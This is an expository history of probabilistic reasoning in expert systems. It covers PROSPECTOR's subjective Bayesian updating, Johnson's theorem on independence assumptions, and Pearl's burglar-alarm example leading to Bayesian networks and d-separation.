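PROSPECTOR used rules like MYCIN's but attached likelihood ratios to them instead of certainty factors. It came from SRI International in Menlo Park, California, where MYCIN had inspired several researchers to try expert systems outside medicine. They first proposed a program to advise farmers on insect pests but could not get funding. According to Nilsson (2010), who worked on PROSPECTOR, Peter Hart and Richard Duda then settled on "hard-rock" minerals such as copper, lead and zinc. The US Geological Survey paid for the work.

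PROSPECTOR was intended for geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site. The geologist could begin by volunteering observations. The program then prompted the geologist for the further observation that would most change the probability of the deposit in question. Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) explain in *PROSPECTOR* that the program represented each type of ore deposit by a network of rules. One rule was that barite lying over sulfides suggests a massive sulfide deposit. Another was that rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest sulfides, so its conclusion helped establish the premise of the first.

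### From two numbers to a probability

Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) set out the arithmetic in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*. Like MYCIN's builders, they lacked adequate statistical samples and had to rely on experts' judgement, but they used those judgements in Bayes' theorem.

For each rule, the expert gave two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent. The second ratio improved on MYCIN, where a rule had no effect if its premise was false.

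In an invented example, suppose a deposit has a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio for a certain rock formation is 36 if it is present and 0.5 if it is absent. Finding the formation raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Establishing its absence lowers the probability to about 0.05.

Geologists are often unsure what they have seen, so PROSPECTOR also accepted a probability for the evidence itself. In exact probability theory, if the geologist is 60% sure of the formation, the probability of a deposit is a weighted average, 60% of 0.80 plus 40% of 0.05. But experts' numbers are rarely consistent with each other. In the example, the two ratios and the prior for the deposit imply that the formation occurs at about 6% of sites. If the expert also says that it occurs at 20% of sites, the weighted average is 0.20, double the prior, before anyone has examined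 the site.

Duda and colleagues dealt with this by interpolating linearly between three probabilities for the hypothesis: one if the evidence is certainly absent, the prior if the evidence is as likely as before, and one if the evidence is certainly present. A geologist who is 60% sure of the formation is halfway between the expert's prior of 20% and certainty, so the deposit's probability is halfway between its prior, 0.10, and its probability if the formation is certainly present, 0.80. That gives 0.45.

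To combine several rules about the same hypothesis, PROSPECTOR converted each result back into an "effective" likelihood ratio, then multiplied the prior odds by the effective ratios of all the rules that applied. A probability of 0.45 is odds of 0.82, which is 7.4 times the prior odds, so the uncertain formation counts as evidence with a ratio of 7.4 instead of 36.

PROSPECTOR followed MYCIN in using the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, but applied them to probabilities. If two independent conditions each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both hold is 0.25. PROSPECTOR used 0.5, which is correct only if neither condition ever occurs without the other. The program thus assumed that conditions within a rule overlapped as much as possible, although it assumed conditional independence between rules.

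### Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR became famous for a prediction about molybdenum, a metal used in steel, at Mount Tolman in Washington State. Researchers gave the program maps of the site from earlier exploration, and it applied rules mainly from two specialists, Victor Hollister and Alan Campbell. It produced a map that graded each part of the area from +5 (highly favourable) to −5 (highly unfavourable).

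The Christian Science Monitor's *High-tech 'prospector' breaks new ground in computer technology* reported in September 1982 that the program had "struck paydirt" by identifying a previously unknown ore deposit. The glossary of a later textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms*, makes the larger claim that PROSPECTOR was instrumental in the 1984 discovery of a deposit worth 100 million dollars.

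In a 1985 letter that Nilsson quotes, Duda, Hart and their colleague René Reboh wrote that a mining company had already found an ore body at the site by drilling more than 200 holes. The company planned an open-pit mine in the largest of the areas that PROSPECTOR rated favourable. It then drilled further for its own purposes, and the results closely matched the program's map, confirming both a large, previously unknown region of ore and areas that PROSPECTOR had marked as barren. Duda, Hart and Reboh called the program's success "scientific rather than economic", because mineral prices were depressed and mining the area would not have been profitable.

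Later drilling could have refuted this prediction, but the prediction is weak evidence for the method of combining probabilities. It concerns one site, with unusually good maps and rules from leading specialists, and nobody ran a rival method on the same maps. The program also only had to rank parts of the site correctly. If two map features repeated the same information, counting both would exaggerate the best and worst grades but might still leave the most promising places at the top.

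Reboh also told the newspaper that when the program and an expert worked on the same problems, their answers agreed to within 6 or 7% on average. SRI had questioned each expert for about 50 hours. The agreement shows that the program reproduced the experts' opinions well, but not that those opinions were right about the ground. Reboh thought the biggest remaining problem was how to handle uncertain and incomplete data.

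SRI delivered the program to the Geological Survey, where Richard McCammon developed a successor. *Prospector II* describes a system that compares a geologist's findings with stored models of mineral deposits, notes the similarities, differences and missing information, and ranks the models.

### The claim that nothing could be learned

Like MYCIN's parallel formula, multiplying likelihood ratios requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Duda and colleagues made both assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation, such as "this site has a massive sulfide deposit" and "it does not". The later dispute was about making both assumptions for every hypothesis on a list of which exactly one is true.

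Pednault, Zucker and Muresan (1981), in *On the independence assumption underlying subjective Bayesian updating*, claimed that with three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, the independence assumptions force every likelihood ratio to equal 1. No evidence could then change the probability of any hypothesis.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, showed that this was false. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, constructed a case with three hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/3, and two pieces of evidence:

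| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ and E₂ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| E₁ without E₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| E₂ without E₁ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each column adds up to 1/3. E₁ behaves like a fair coin toss, while E₂ occurs exactly when H₁ is true. Because the coin toss is independent of everything else, both assumptions hold. For example, if H₂ is false, E₁ and E₂ each have probability 1/2, and the probability that both occur is 1/4. Yet observing E₂ raises the probability of H₁ from 1/3 to 1.

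Glymour traced the mistake to a theorem that A. B. S. Hussain published in a 1972 paper on pattern recognition. According to the theorem, if pieces of evidence are independent both overall and given each hypothesis, none of them can be relevant to any hypothesis. Pednault and colleagues had relied on this result, but Hussain's derivation contained an algebraic error. The journal printed Glymour's correction as "recommended by E. Pednault".

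Glymour agreed that the assumptions were far too strong, and wanted only to refute the idea that they made the program's Bayesian part useless. In his example, the evidence rules out two hypotheses completely. He left open whether Pednault and colleagues would be right if evidence could never reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero.

### Johnson's theorem

Rodney Johnson of the US Naval Research Laboratory settled the matter within months in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985). He first changed Glymour's example so that E₂ has a probability of 1/2 under H₁, 1/3 under H₂ and 1/6 under H₃. The assumptions still hold, and seeing E₂ raises the probability of H₁ from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers that of H₃ to 1/6. Evidence can therefore change the probabilities under these assumptions without ruling out any hypothesis.

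E₁ is still an irrelevant coin toss in that example. With four hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4, Johnson could make both pieces of evidence matter:

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E₁ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each piece of evidence has an overall probability of 1/2. Seeing E₁ lowers the probability of H₁ to 1/6 and raises that of H₂ to 1/3, but leaves H₃ and H₄ at 1/4. Then seeing E₂ lowers H₃ to 1/6 and raises H₄ to 1/3, but leaves H₁ and H₂ unchanged. The probability of each hypothesis therefore changes with only one of the two pieces of evidence.

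Johnson proved in general that if three or more hypotheses are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and both independence assumptions hold for each, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis.

The proof needs only school algebra. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of E₁ and E₂, and *c* the probability that both occur. For each hypothesis Hᵢ, let hᵢ be its prior, and let aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ be the probabilities that Hᵢ is true and that E₁, E₂ or both occur with it. Hypotheses with a prior of 0 or 1 can be set aside, since no evidence changes them. Independence given Hᵢ, and independence given its negation, then mean:

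cᵢ·hᵢ = aᵢ·bᵢ

(c − cᵢ)·(1 − hᵢ) = (a − aᵢ)·(b − bᵢ)

Multiplying out the second equation produces the terms cᵢ·hᵢ and aᵢ·bᵢ on opposite sides. By the first equation these are equal, so they cancel and leave:

a·b − a·bᵢ − aᵢ·b = c·(1 − hᵢ) − cᵢ

There is one such equation for each of the *n* hypotheses. Because exactly one hypothesis is true, the aᵢ add up to *a*, the bᵢ to *b*, the cᵢ to *c* and the hᵢ to 1. Adding all the equations together therefore gives:

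(n − 2)·a·b = (n − 2)·c

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows, which is why the assumptions cause no such difficulty for a single hypothesis and its negation. With three or more, dividing by n − 2 gives c = a·b, so the two pieces of evidence are independent in the whole population. Pednault and colleagues had followed the same route before relying on Hussain's theorem. Johnson instead put a·b in place of *c* in the earlier equation and divided by hᵢ, which gives:

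(a − P(E₁ | Hᵢ)) × (b − P(E₂ | Hᵢ)) = 0

One of the brackets must be zero. If the first is zero, E₁ is just as probable under Hᵢ as it is overall, so seeing E₁ does not change the probability of Hᵢ. If the second is zero, the same is true of E₂. With more than two pieces of evidence, the argument applies to every pair, so if one of them changes the probability of a hypothesis, none of the others can.

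For a diagnostic program, this is almost as bad as the original claim. If a patient has exactly one of five diseases and the doctor knows ten symptoms, at least nine would have to be irrelevant to each disease. The result also applies to MYCIN's parallel formula, under Heckerman's reading of certainty factors as likelihood ratios. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later set the theorem as an exercise in his probability textbook, under the heading *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*.

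Johnson advised keeping the assumption of independence given each hypothesis and dropping the assumption of independence given its negation. He thought the first was often reasonable, at least as an approximation, and illustrated the difference with two instruments that measure the same quantity. Suppose two thermometers have small, unrelated errors. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, one thermometer's error gives no information about the other's, so the readings are independent. If we know only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a reading of 35 on one thermometer makes a reading near 35 on the other very likely, because both are accurate. The second assumption therefore fails for good instruments.

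Dropping the second assumption leads back to simple Bayes, which a rule with a fixed likelihood ratio can't reproduce. The ratio's denominator is the average probability of the evidence under the rival hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Those weights change as evidence comes in, so the ratio should change too.

### Three jars of jelly beans

Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, illustrated the problem with three opaque jars. One contains a white and a black jelly bean, another two white beans, and the third two black beans. A person is handed a jar at random and may draw one bean at a time, but must put it back before drawing again.

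The natural rule for the mixed jar would be "if the bean is black, then change belief in the mixed jar by so much". The correct probabilities show why no number will do:

| Beans drawn so far | Mixed jar | All-white jar | All-black jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black, then black | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| White | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| White, then black | 1 | 0 | 0 |

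If the first bean drawn is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at 1/3, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a black bean follows a white one, the ratio is infinite, because only the mixed jar contains both colours. If a black bean follows another black one, the probability of the mixed jar falls from 1/3 to 1/5, a ratio of 1/2. The ratio for a black bean varies because the earlier draws rule out different jars.

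The draws are independent once the jar is known, so the first assumption holds exactly. The second fails badly because, if the jar is *not* the mixed one, the first bean reveals the colour of every later bean.

A program that ignored this and used the first-draw ratios throughout would soon produce inconsistent probabilities. For the all-black jar, the ratio for a black bean is 4, because that jar always yields a black bean and the other two taken together yield one with probability 1/4. After two black beans, the all-black jar would have a probability of 8/9 and the mixed jar would still have 1/3, so the probabilities of the three jars would add up to 1.22.

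One can force the problem into rules by writing a rule for each combination of draws. For two draws, the mixed jar alone needs six rules, and adding one more white and one more black bean to each jar makes the number of rules grow faster than the number of draws. The direct calculation takes one step per draw, which multiplies each jar's probability by the chance of drawing that colour from it and rescales the results so that they total 1. A Bayesian network for the problem therefore treats the jar as a single variable with three possible values rather than as three separate hypotheses.

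Heckerman and Horvitz saw the jars as an example of a general difference between certain and uncertain knowledge. If evidence proves a hypothesis, it does so whatever else is known, so a rule connecting the two is modular, meaning it can stand alone. Rule-based programs began with certain knowledge, and adding a number to each rule did not make uncertain knowledge modular.

### How large were the errors?

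Johnson's theorem shows that the assumptions are almost never exactly true, but not how far wrong the answers are when the assumptions are false. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas measured this in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (1986), using artificial problems for which they could compute the right answer. They generated 800 random networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one hypothesis. The two pieces of evidence were independent of each other in the population in half of the networks and associated in the rest.

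The researchers then removed every network with a pattern they considered counterintuitive, such as one where a single piece of evidence supports the hypothesis but both together count against it. They kept a network only if the probability of the hypothesis with exactly one piece of evidence present lay between its probability with neither and its probability with both. Only 139 networks passed. For each, they supposed that a user might assign each piece of evidence a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, for 25 combinations per network and 3,475 test cases in all. They compared PROSPECTOR's answers with those from a method that changes the probabilities of the evidence while preserving the associations in the original table.

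| | Independent evidence | Associated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks kept | 66 | 73 |
| Solved best by multiplying ratios | 61 | 58 |
| Solved best by the AND rule | 5 | 9 |
| Solved best by the OR rule | 0 | 6 |
| Average error in the probability | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Average of each network's largest error | 0.055 | 0.083 |

These errors are small. An answer of 0.72 instead of 0.70 would rarely change a decision about drilling. Multiplying ratios was also usually the best of the three rules, even when the evidence was associated.

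But comparing the two columns does not test PROSPECTOR's assumptions. "Independent" here means independent in the whole population, while PROSPECTOR needed the evidence to be independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. Many networks in the first column would therefore have violated those assumptions too.

Yadrick and colleagues also found that the error grew as the evidence became stronger, so the program was most accurate when the evidence hardly affected the hypothesis and there was little need for the program. They worked through a case resembling parts of PROSPECTOR's real mineral networks. The hypothesis has a prior of 0.05, and the two pieces of evidence occur independently of each other, at 1% and 2% of sites. The first piece alone raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.60, the second alone raises it to 0.70, and the two together raise it to 0.95.

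If both pieces of evidence are definitely present, PROSPECTOR's formulas give the hypothesis a probability of 0.985, close to the correct 0.95. The error is much larger when the user is unsure. Suppose the user gives each piece of evidence a probability of 0.5. There is then a one-in-four chance that neither is present, and the correct probability of the hypothesis is about 0.57. PROSPECTOR's formulas raise the probability from a prior of 0.05 to 0.32 on the first piece of evidence alone and to 0.37 on the second alone. Multiplying the likelihood ratios implied by these two updates gives a combined probability of 0.84.

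Adams found that the program's assumptions limit the product of the two posteriors to at most the prior, which is 0.05. In this case the product is 0.42, so the assumptions do not hold. Prospectors hope to find rare deposits with a few strong signs, so the average error of 0.014 is a poor guide to the cases that matter most.

The 661 discarded networks limit the conclusion further. PROSPECTOR's error on such networks often exceeded 0.50, so the low averages describe its accuracy only on problems that already suited it. The researchers said they discarded the other networks to give the program a fair test. The proportion discarded, 83%, is about what randomly filled tables should produce, because four probabilities in random order would pass the filter one time in six. It therefore does not show how often real problems are unsuitable.

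However, some of the discarded patterns are ordinary, including that of the mixed jar. The jar's probability is 1/5 after two white beans, 1/5 after two black ones and 1 after one of each, so the filter would have removed this pattern. With one bean of each colour, the first-draw ratios leave the jar's probability at 1/3 instead of the correct 1, an error of 0.67. The same pattern can arise whenever a hypothesis lies between two rivals, such as a moderate temperature between a low and a high one. To recognise it in advance, a system builder would have to ask the expert about combinations of evidence, as Clancey had found with MYCIN's rules.

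## The burglar alarm: two causes competing to explain one event

Rules fail in the jelly-bean example because only one of the three hypotheses can be true. They also fail when two hypotheses could easily both be true but each is a possible cause of the same event. Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, gave what became the standard example, a story about a burglar alarm. Both researchers worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had begun looking for ways to use exact probability in expert systems.

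In the story, a neighbour telephones Mr Holmes to say she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he prepares to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the way, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. He now thinks a burglary less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated and can happen on the same day, like the cold and the allergy that might explain a sneeze. News of an earthquake affects Holmes's belief in a burglary only because he has reason to think the alarm went off.

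### What the rules conclude

Heckerman uses a version with two neighbours. Dr Watson, who calls first, is a practical joker. Mrs Gibbons sometimes drinks but is far more reliable, and she also reports the alarm. Holmes then turns on the radio to find out whether there has been an earthquake. A small set of MYCIN-style rules covers the story:

| Rule | Certainty factor |
|---|---|
| If Watson calls, then the alarm sounded | 0.5 |
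| If Mrs Gibbons calls, then the alarm sounded | 0.9 |
| If the alarm sounded, then there was a burglary | 0.99 |
| If the newscast reports an earthquake, then there was an earthquake | 0.9998 |
| If there was an earthquake, then the alarm sounded | 0.96 |

MYCIN's formulas combine the two calls into a factor of 0.95 for the alarm, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.94 for a burglary. So far the rules work well, and Heckerman considers them an improvement on simple Bayes. Both neighbours are reacting to the alarm, so their calls are not conditionally independent given a burglary. Even if Holmes knew there had been a burglary, a call from Watson would make him expect one from Mrs Gibbons. The rules account for this connection by linking both calls to the alarm first, whereas simple Bayes would miss it by linking each call directly to the burglary.

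Then Holmes hears the newscast about the earthquake. The factor for the alarm rises from 0.95 to 0.998. It should rise, because he now has a possible cause for the alarm as well as two witnesses. But the rule "if the alarm sounded, then there was a burglary" passes the increase on, and the factor for a burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99 when it should have fallen. Even if neither neighbour had called, the newscast alone would have produced a factor of 0.95 for a burglary.

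Heckerman tries to repair this with a negative rule from earthquake to burglary, with a factor of −0.7. He rejects the rule because it would apply whether or not anyone had called, and an earthquake is not evidence against a burglary unless there is an alarm to explain.

Replacing the −0.7 with another number would not work either. With −0.7, the factor for a burglary after both calls and the newscast is 0.96, still higher than before the news. Changing it to −0.93 gives 0.83, the correct value under the probabilities that Heckerman supplies for the story. But with that rule and no calls, the newscast alone would give a factor of 0.29 for a burglary instead of the correct 0.

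A builder can get the right answers by writing a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz did this for the original story with one caller. Their rules give a burglary a factor of 0.8 if the neighbour calls and the radio reports no earthquake, but 0.1 if she calls and it does. The rules leave out the alarm, so a reader could not tell why a reported earthquake weakens the case for a burglary. The number of rules also grows quickly. If the radio signal were poor and Holmes had to infer the earthquake from ten small clues, the rules would have to cover more than a thousand combinations of clues.

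### Detachment and locality

System builders liked rules because they could add or remove one without rewriting the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) pointed out in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that this view confused two properties. Rules are syntactically modular if the program still runs after someone adds or removes one, and semantically modular if the other rules are also still correct. All rules are syntactically modular by design, and the "myth" is that this makes them semantically modular too.

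Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, divided the modularity of logical rules into two principles. Detachment allows someone who has established a rule's premise to draw its conclusion no matter how they established the premise. Locality allows them to draw it no matter what else they know. For example, a surveyor who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they do not intersect. It makes no difference whether they measured the lines or read in a textbook that they were parallel, or what they know about the other lines in the drawing.

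The rule from alarm to burglary violates detachment. Holmes should believe more strongly in a burglary if he believes in the alarm because his neighbours heard it, but not if he believes in it because he has learned of an earthquake. The negative rule from earthquake to burglary violates locality, because it is right only if Holmes already has evidence of an alarm.

Pearl explained the failure of detachment by separating diagnostic inference, which goes from an effect to its cause, from predictive inference, which goes from a cause to its effect. One diagnostic inference can follow another, as when Holmes reasons from the calls to the alarm and from the alarm to a burglary. But a diagnostic inference should not follow a predictive one, as it does when the rules lead from the earthquake to the alarm and then to a burglary. Kim and Pearl's method avoids this mistake by storing the support a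 variable gets from its causes separately from the support it gets from its effects. MYCIN kept a single number for each hypothesis, so it lost this distinction.

Logical rules avoid these failures because a proof holds whatever else is known. Heckerman argues that an uncertain rule summarises mechanisms that nobody has described. A burglary sometimes fails to set off the alarm, perhaps because of a flat battery or a careful burglar, and the number on the rule combines all such exceptions. If new information concerns one of them, the number alone does not show how to adjust for it.

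Uncertain rules can be modular in very simple cases. Heckerman and Horvitz describe two urns, one with one white ball and two black balls, the other with two white balls and one black ball. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, replacing each ball before drawing the next. Every white ball has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for the mostly black urn, whatever came before, so a rule with a fixed certainty factor of −0.5 is exactly right. Without replacement, the rule fails, because two black balls in a row now prove that it is the mostly black urn.

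They also found that modular updating is essentially impossible when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses, unless no other rule bears on either hypothesis. That exception hardly ever applies in medicine, because most symptoms have several possible causes and doctors usually have other evidence about at least one of them.

### Many reports from one source

Detachment also fails when pieces of evidence overlap, as when reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl all came from one source. Heckerman took the example from Henrion's *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (1986), where the source is an unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow.

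A modular rule from "newspaper report" to "thousands dead" has the same strength whether or not the newspaper did its own reporting. Henrion wrote that none of the better-known schemes for uncertain reasoning could distinguish independent sources from correlated ones. Each had a built-in assumption about dependence that the user could not change.

The solution is to represent the interview as a separate variable between the deaths and the reports. Suppose the person interviewed claims thousands of deaths with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Each news outlet carries the claim with probability 0.9 if the interview contained it and 0.02 otherwise. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 4.3, and three reports together have a ratio of 5.0. More reports could never push the ratio above 5, because they are only evidence of what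 was said in the interview. Three modular rules would multiply the three reports' individual ratios and get about 77.

### Graph and tables

A Bayesian network includes such in-between variables. It consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node in the graph is a variable, such as whether the alarm sounded. Arrows show direct dependence, and builders usually draw them from cause to effect. The arrows may not form a cycle, so following them never leads back to the starting node. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and its table gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A variable with no parents has a prior.

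In Heckerman's network for the Holmes story, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from earthquake to newscast, and from alarm to each of the two calls. He supplies these probabilities:

| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | Burglary, earthquake | 0.01 with neither, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both |
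| Newscast reports an earthquake | Earthquake | 0.9 if there was one, 0.0002 if not |
| Watson calls | Alarm | 0.8 if it sounded, 0.4 if not |
| Mrs Gibbons calls | Alarm | 0.4 if it sounded, 0.04 if not |

These 12 numbers determine the entire joint distribution, which has 63 independent entries for six yes/no variables. To see why, write *e* for earthquake, *b* for burglary, *a* for alarm, *n* for newscast, and *w* and *g* for the calls from Watson and Mrs Gibbons. The rules of probability always allow a joint distribution to be written as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones:

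P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b | e) × P(a | e, b) × P(n | e, b, a) × P(w | e, b, a, n) × P(g | e, b, a, n, w)

This step saves nothing, since the six factors need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers, or 63 in all. The saving comes from the missing arrows. There is no arrow from earthquake to burglary, so P(b | e) is just P(b). Watson's only parent is the alarm, so P(w | e, b, a, n) is just P(w | a). Removing every unnecessary condition in this way leaves:

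P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b) × P(a | e, b) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a)

In any Bayesian network, the joint probability is likewise the product of every variable's probability given its parents. For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no report on the news and calls from both neighbours is 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 3 in 100,000.

A missing arrow represents an assumption about the world. Leaving out the arrow from burglary to Watson's call, for example, means assuming that a burglary affects whether he calls only by setting off the alarm. Heckerman and Horvitz note that this would be wrong if Holmes thought Watson might be the thief. Certainty factors also depend on independence assumptions, but the formulas impose them on every rule. The builder of a network can choose which independence assumptions to make and add an arrow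 wherever one is false.

### Reading independence from the arrows

The graph also implies independencies that nobody stated when drawing it. Three patterns of arrows are enough to find them:

| Pattern | Example | If the middle variable is unknown | If the middle variable is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Burglary → alarm → Watson's call | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork | Watson's call ← alarm → Mrs Gibbons's call | Dependent | Independent |
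| Collider | Burglary → alarm ← earthquake | Independent | Dependent |

In the chain, a burglary raises Watson's probability of calling from 40% to 78%. If Holmes knows that the alarm sounded, that probability is 80% with or without a burglary. In the fork, a call from Watson makes the alarm more likely, which raises Mrs Gibbons's probability of calling from 4.4% to 4.7%. If Holmes knows that the alarm sounded, her probability of calling is 40% whether or not Watson calls.

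In the collider, by contrast, burglary and earthquake are independent until Holmes learns about the alarm. Evidence for one then counts against the other, an effect called explaining away. He does not need to be certain that the alarm sounded, because evidence of its effects, such as a neighbour's call, is enough to make the two causes dependent.

Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, turned these patterns into a general test, later called d-separation, for whether two variables are independent given a set of observations. One checks every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Observing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless its middle variable, or any variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows, is observed. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the observations.

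Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrates the test with a slippery pavement. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Two paths connect rain and the sprinkler, one through a fork at the season and the other through a collider at the wet pavement. Someone who knows the season, but nothing about the pavement, learns nothing about the sprinkler from hearing that it rained. If that person then slips, the path through the collider opens, and the rain makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

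The test finds all the independencies that follow from the graph alone, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. It needs no probabilities, so an expert can check whether a network's assumptions are reasonable before estimating any. Particular probabilities can create further independencies by coincidence, which the graph does not show.

### Holmes's answer

To find the probability of a burglary after both calls, one adds up all the entries of the joint distribution in which there is a burglary and both neighbours call, then divides by the total for all entries in which both call. The same method gives the probability of any variable after any set of observations:

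| What Holmes has heard | Alarm | Earthquake | Burglary | Burglary as a CF, from the network | Burglary as a CF, from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 0.03% | 0.010% | 0 | 0 |
| Both calls | 17% | 0.12% | 0.160% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 84% | 0.059% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| The newscast only | 12% | 57% | 0.010% | 0 | 0.95 |

The certainty factors for the network come from Heckerman's formula, which converts a likelihood ratio into a certainty factor. The same formula, applied to the network's probabilities, gives the factors on the five rules. For example, Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm sounded than if it had not, and a likelihood ratio of 2 converts to a factor of 0.5. The differences in the last two columns therefore come entirely from how the two methods combine the numbers.

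Both neighbours call in 30.5% of cases with a burglary and 1.9% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, which raises the probability of a burglary from 0.010% to 0.160%. The newscast hardly changes the 30.5%, since a burglary would very probably have set off the alarm anyway. But it makes an alarm without a burglary much more likely, so the 1.9% rises to 5.2%. The ratio falls to 5.9, and the probability of a burglary to 0.059%.

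That is still almost six times the prior, so the earthquake explains only part of the evidence. Even a real earthquake sets off this alarm only one time in five, and the newscast could be wrong, since false reports (2 in 10,000) are almost as common as earthquakes (3 in 10,000). How strongly one cause explains away another depends on how well it accounts for what happened, and a fixed negative rule could not reflect this.

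Simple Bayes is almost as accurate as the rules on the two calls, despite the rules' better structure. Multiplying the calls' separate likelihood ratios for a burglary gives 16.9, compared with 16.8 for the rules and an exact value of 16.0. The serious error appears only when a second cause is introduced.

Because burglaries are so rare in the example, all the answers are below 1%, and Holmes might do the same thing whichever method he used. The error would matter more if burglaries were more common. With a prior of 10% and the other numbers unchanged, the probability of a burglary would be 64% after the calls and 39% after the newscast, whereas the rules would raise it to 90%. A doctor who used such rules could become more confident of one disease after finding good evidence for another that explains the same symptom. The example is invented, so it cannot show how often real programs made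 this mistake.

### Where the networks came from

Graphs of this kind are much older than expert systems. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright used arrows to represent causes, in a method that economists and sociologists later adopted as path analysis. In 1961 the statistician I. J. Good used similar graphs for yes/no events with several possible causes. Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagrams, published in 1981, add decisions and preferences to the uncertain variables. Greg Cooper, who had helped test the precision of MYCIN's certainty factors, wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis on NESTOR, a medical program he built around a closely related kind of causal network.

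Pearl's main addition was to use the graph for the calculation itself. In his account, earlier researchers used graphs to describe a probability distribution compactly, then calculated probabilities by manipulating formulas. His 1982 paper treated each node as a simple processor that exchanged numbers with its neighbours until all the probabilities were consistent. The method worked only for trees, in which each variable has at most one parent, so it could not represent two independent causes of an alarm. Kim and Pearl removed that restriction the following year.

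The idea came from a paper on reading that Pearl read in the late 1970s. In it, the psychologist David Rumelhart argued that readers use letters to work out words and also use their expectations about words to recognise letters. Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, quotes Pearl recalling that this two-way reasoning resembled Bayes' theorem, but that neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR's networks could do it. Pearl also decided that conditional independence was the key to organising probabilistic knowledge, and set out to study systematically how graphs could represent it.

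Pearl settled on a name in 1985. His former student Edward Purcell remembers Pearl asking him to choose between "Bayes net" and "Bayesian network", and he voted for the second as "more poetic". Others in the 1980s wrote "belief network" or "causal network". Pearl published a long paper in 1986 and collected the theory and methods in his 1988 book. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, called the book the best summary of the approach, but described the ideas as "a product of many hands".

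Influence diagrams came first and had much of the same structure, but they had little effect on automated reasoning. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, says this was because they lacked a formal basis for reading independencies from the graph and computing with it efficiently. He is not a neutral judge, since his own work supplied that basis.

In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl later described the change from rules to networks as a decision to model the subject instead of the procedures experts apply to it. A MYCIN rule was an instruction for changing a belief when certain evidence came in. The tables for Holmes's alarm describe how the alarm behaves, and he can use the same tables to infer a burglary from the calls or to predict the calls from an earthquake.

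### What the expert has to supply

Rule-based programs reasoned from evidence to hypothesis, so their rules had to run in that direction, which in diagnosis is from effect to cause. Kim and Pearl instead asked for the probability of an effect given its causes, citing psychological research which found that people judge these probabilities more easily and accurately.

Probabilities of effects given causes are also more stable than probabilities of causes given effects, as in medicine. If burglaries were ten times as common, the probability of a burglary given an alarm would rise from 0.9% to 8.6%, but the probability of an alarm given a burglary would stay at 95%. Interpreting certainty factors as likelihood ratios solves only part of this problem. The strength of the rule from alarm to burglary would no longer depend on the burglary rate, but it would still depend on how often earthquakes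 occur, since they can also set off the alarm.

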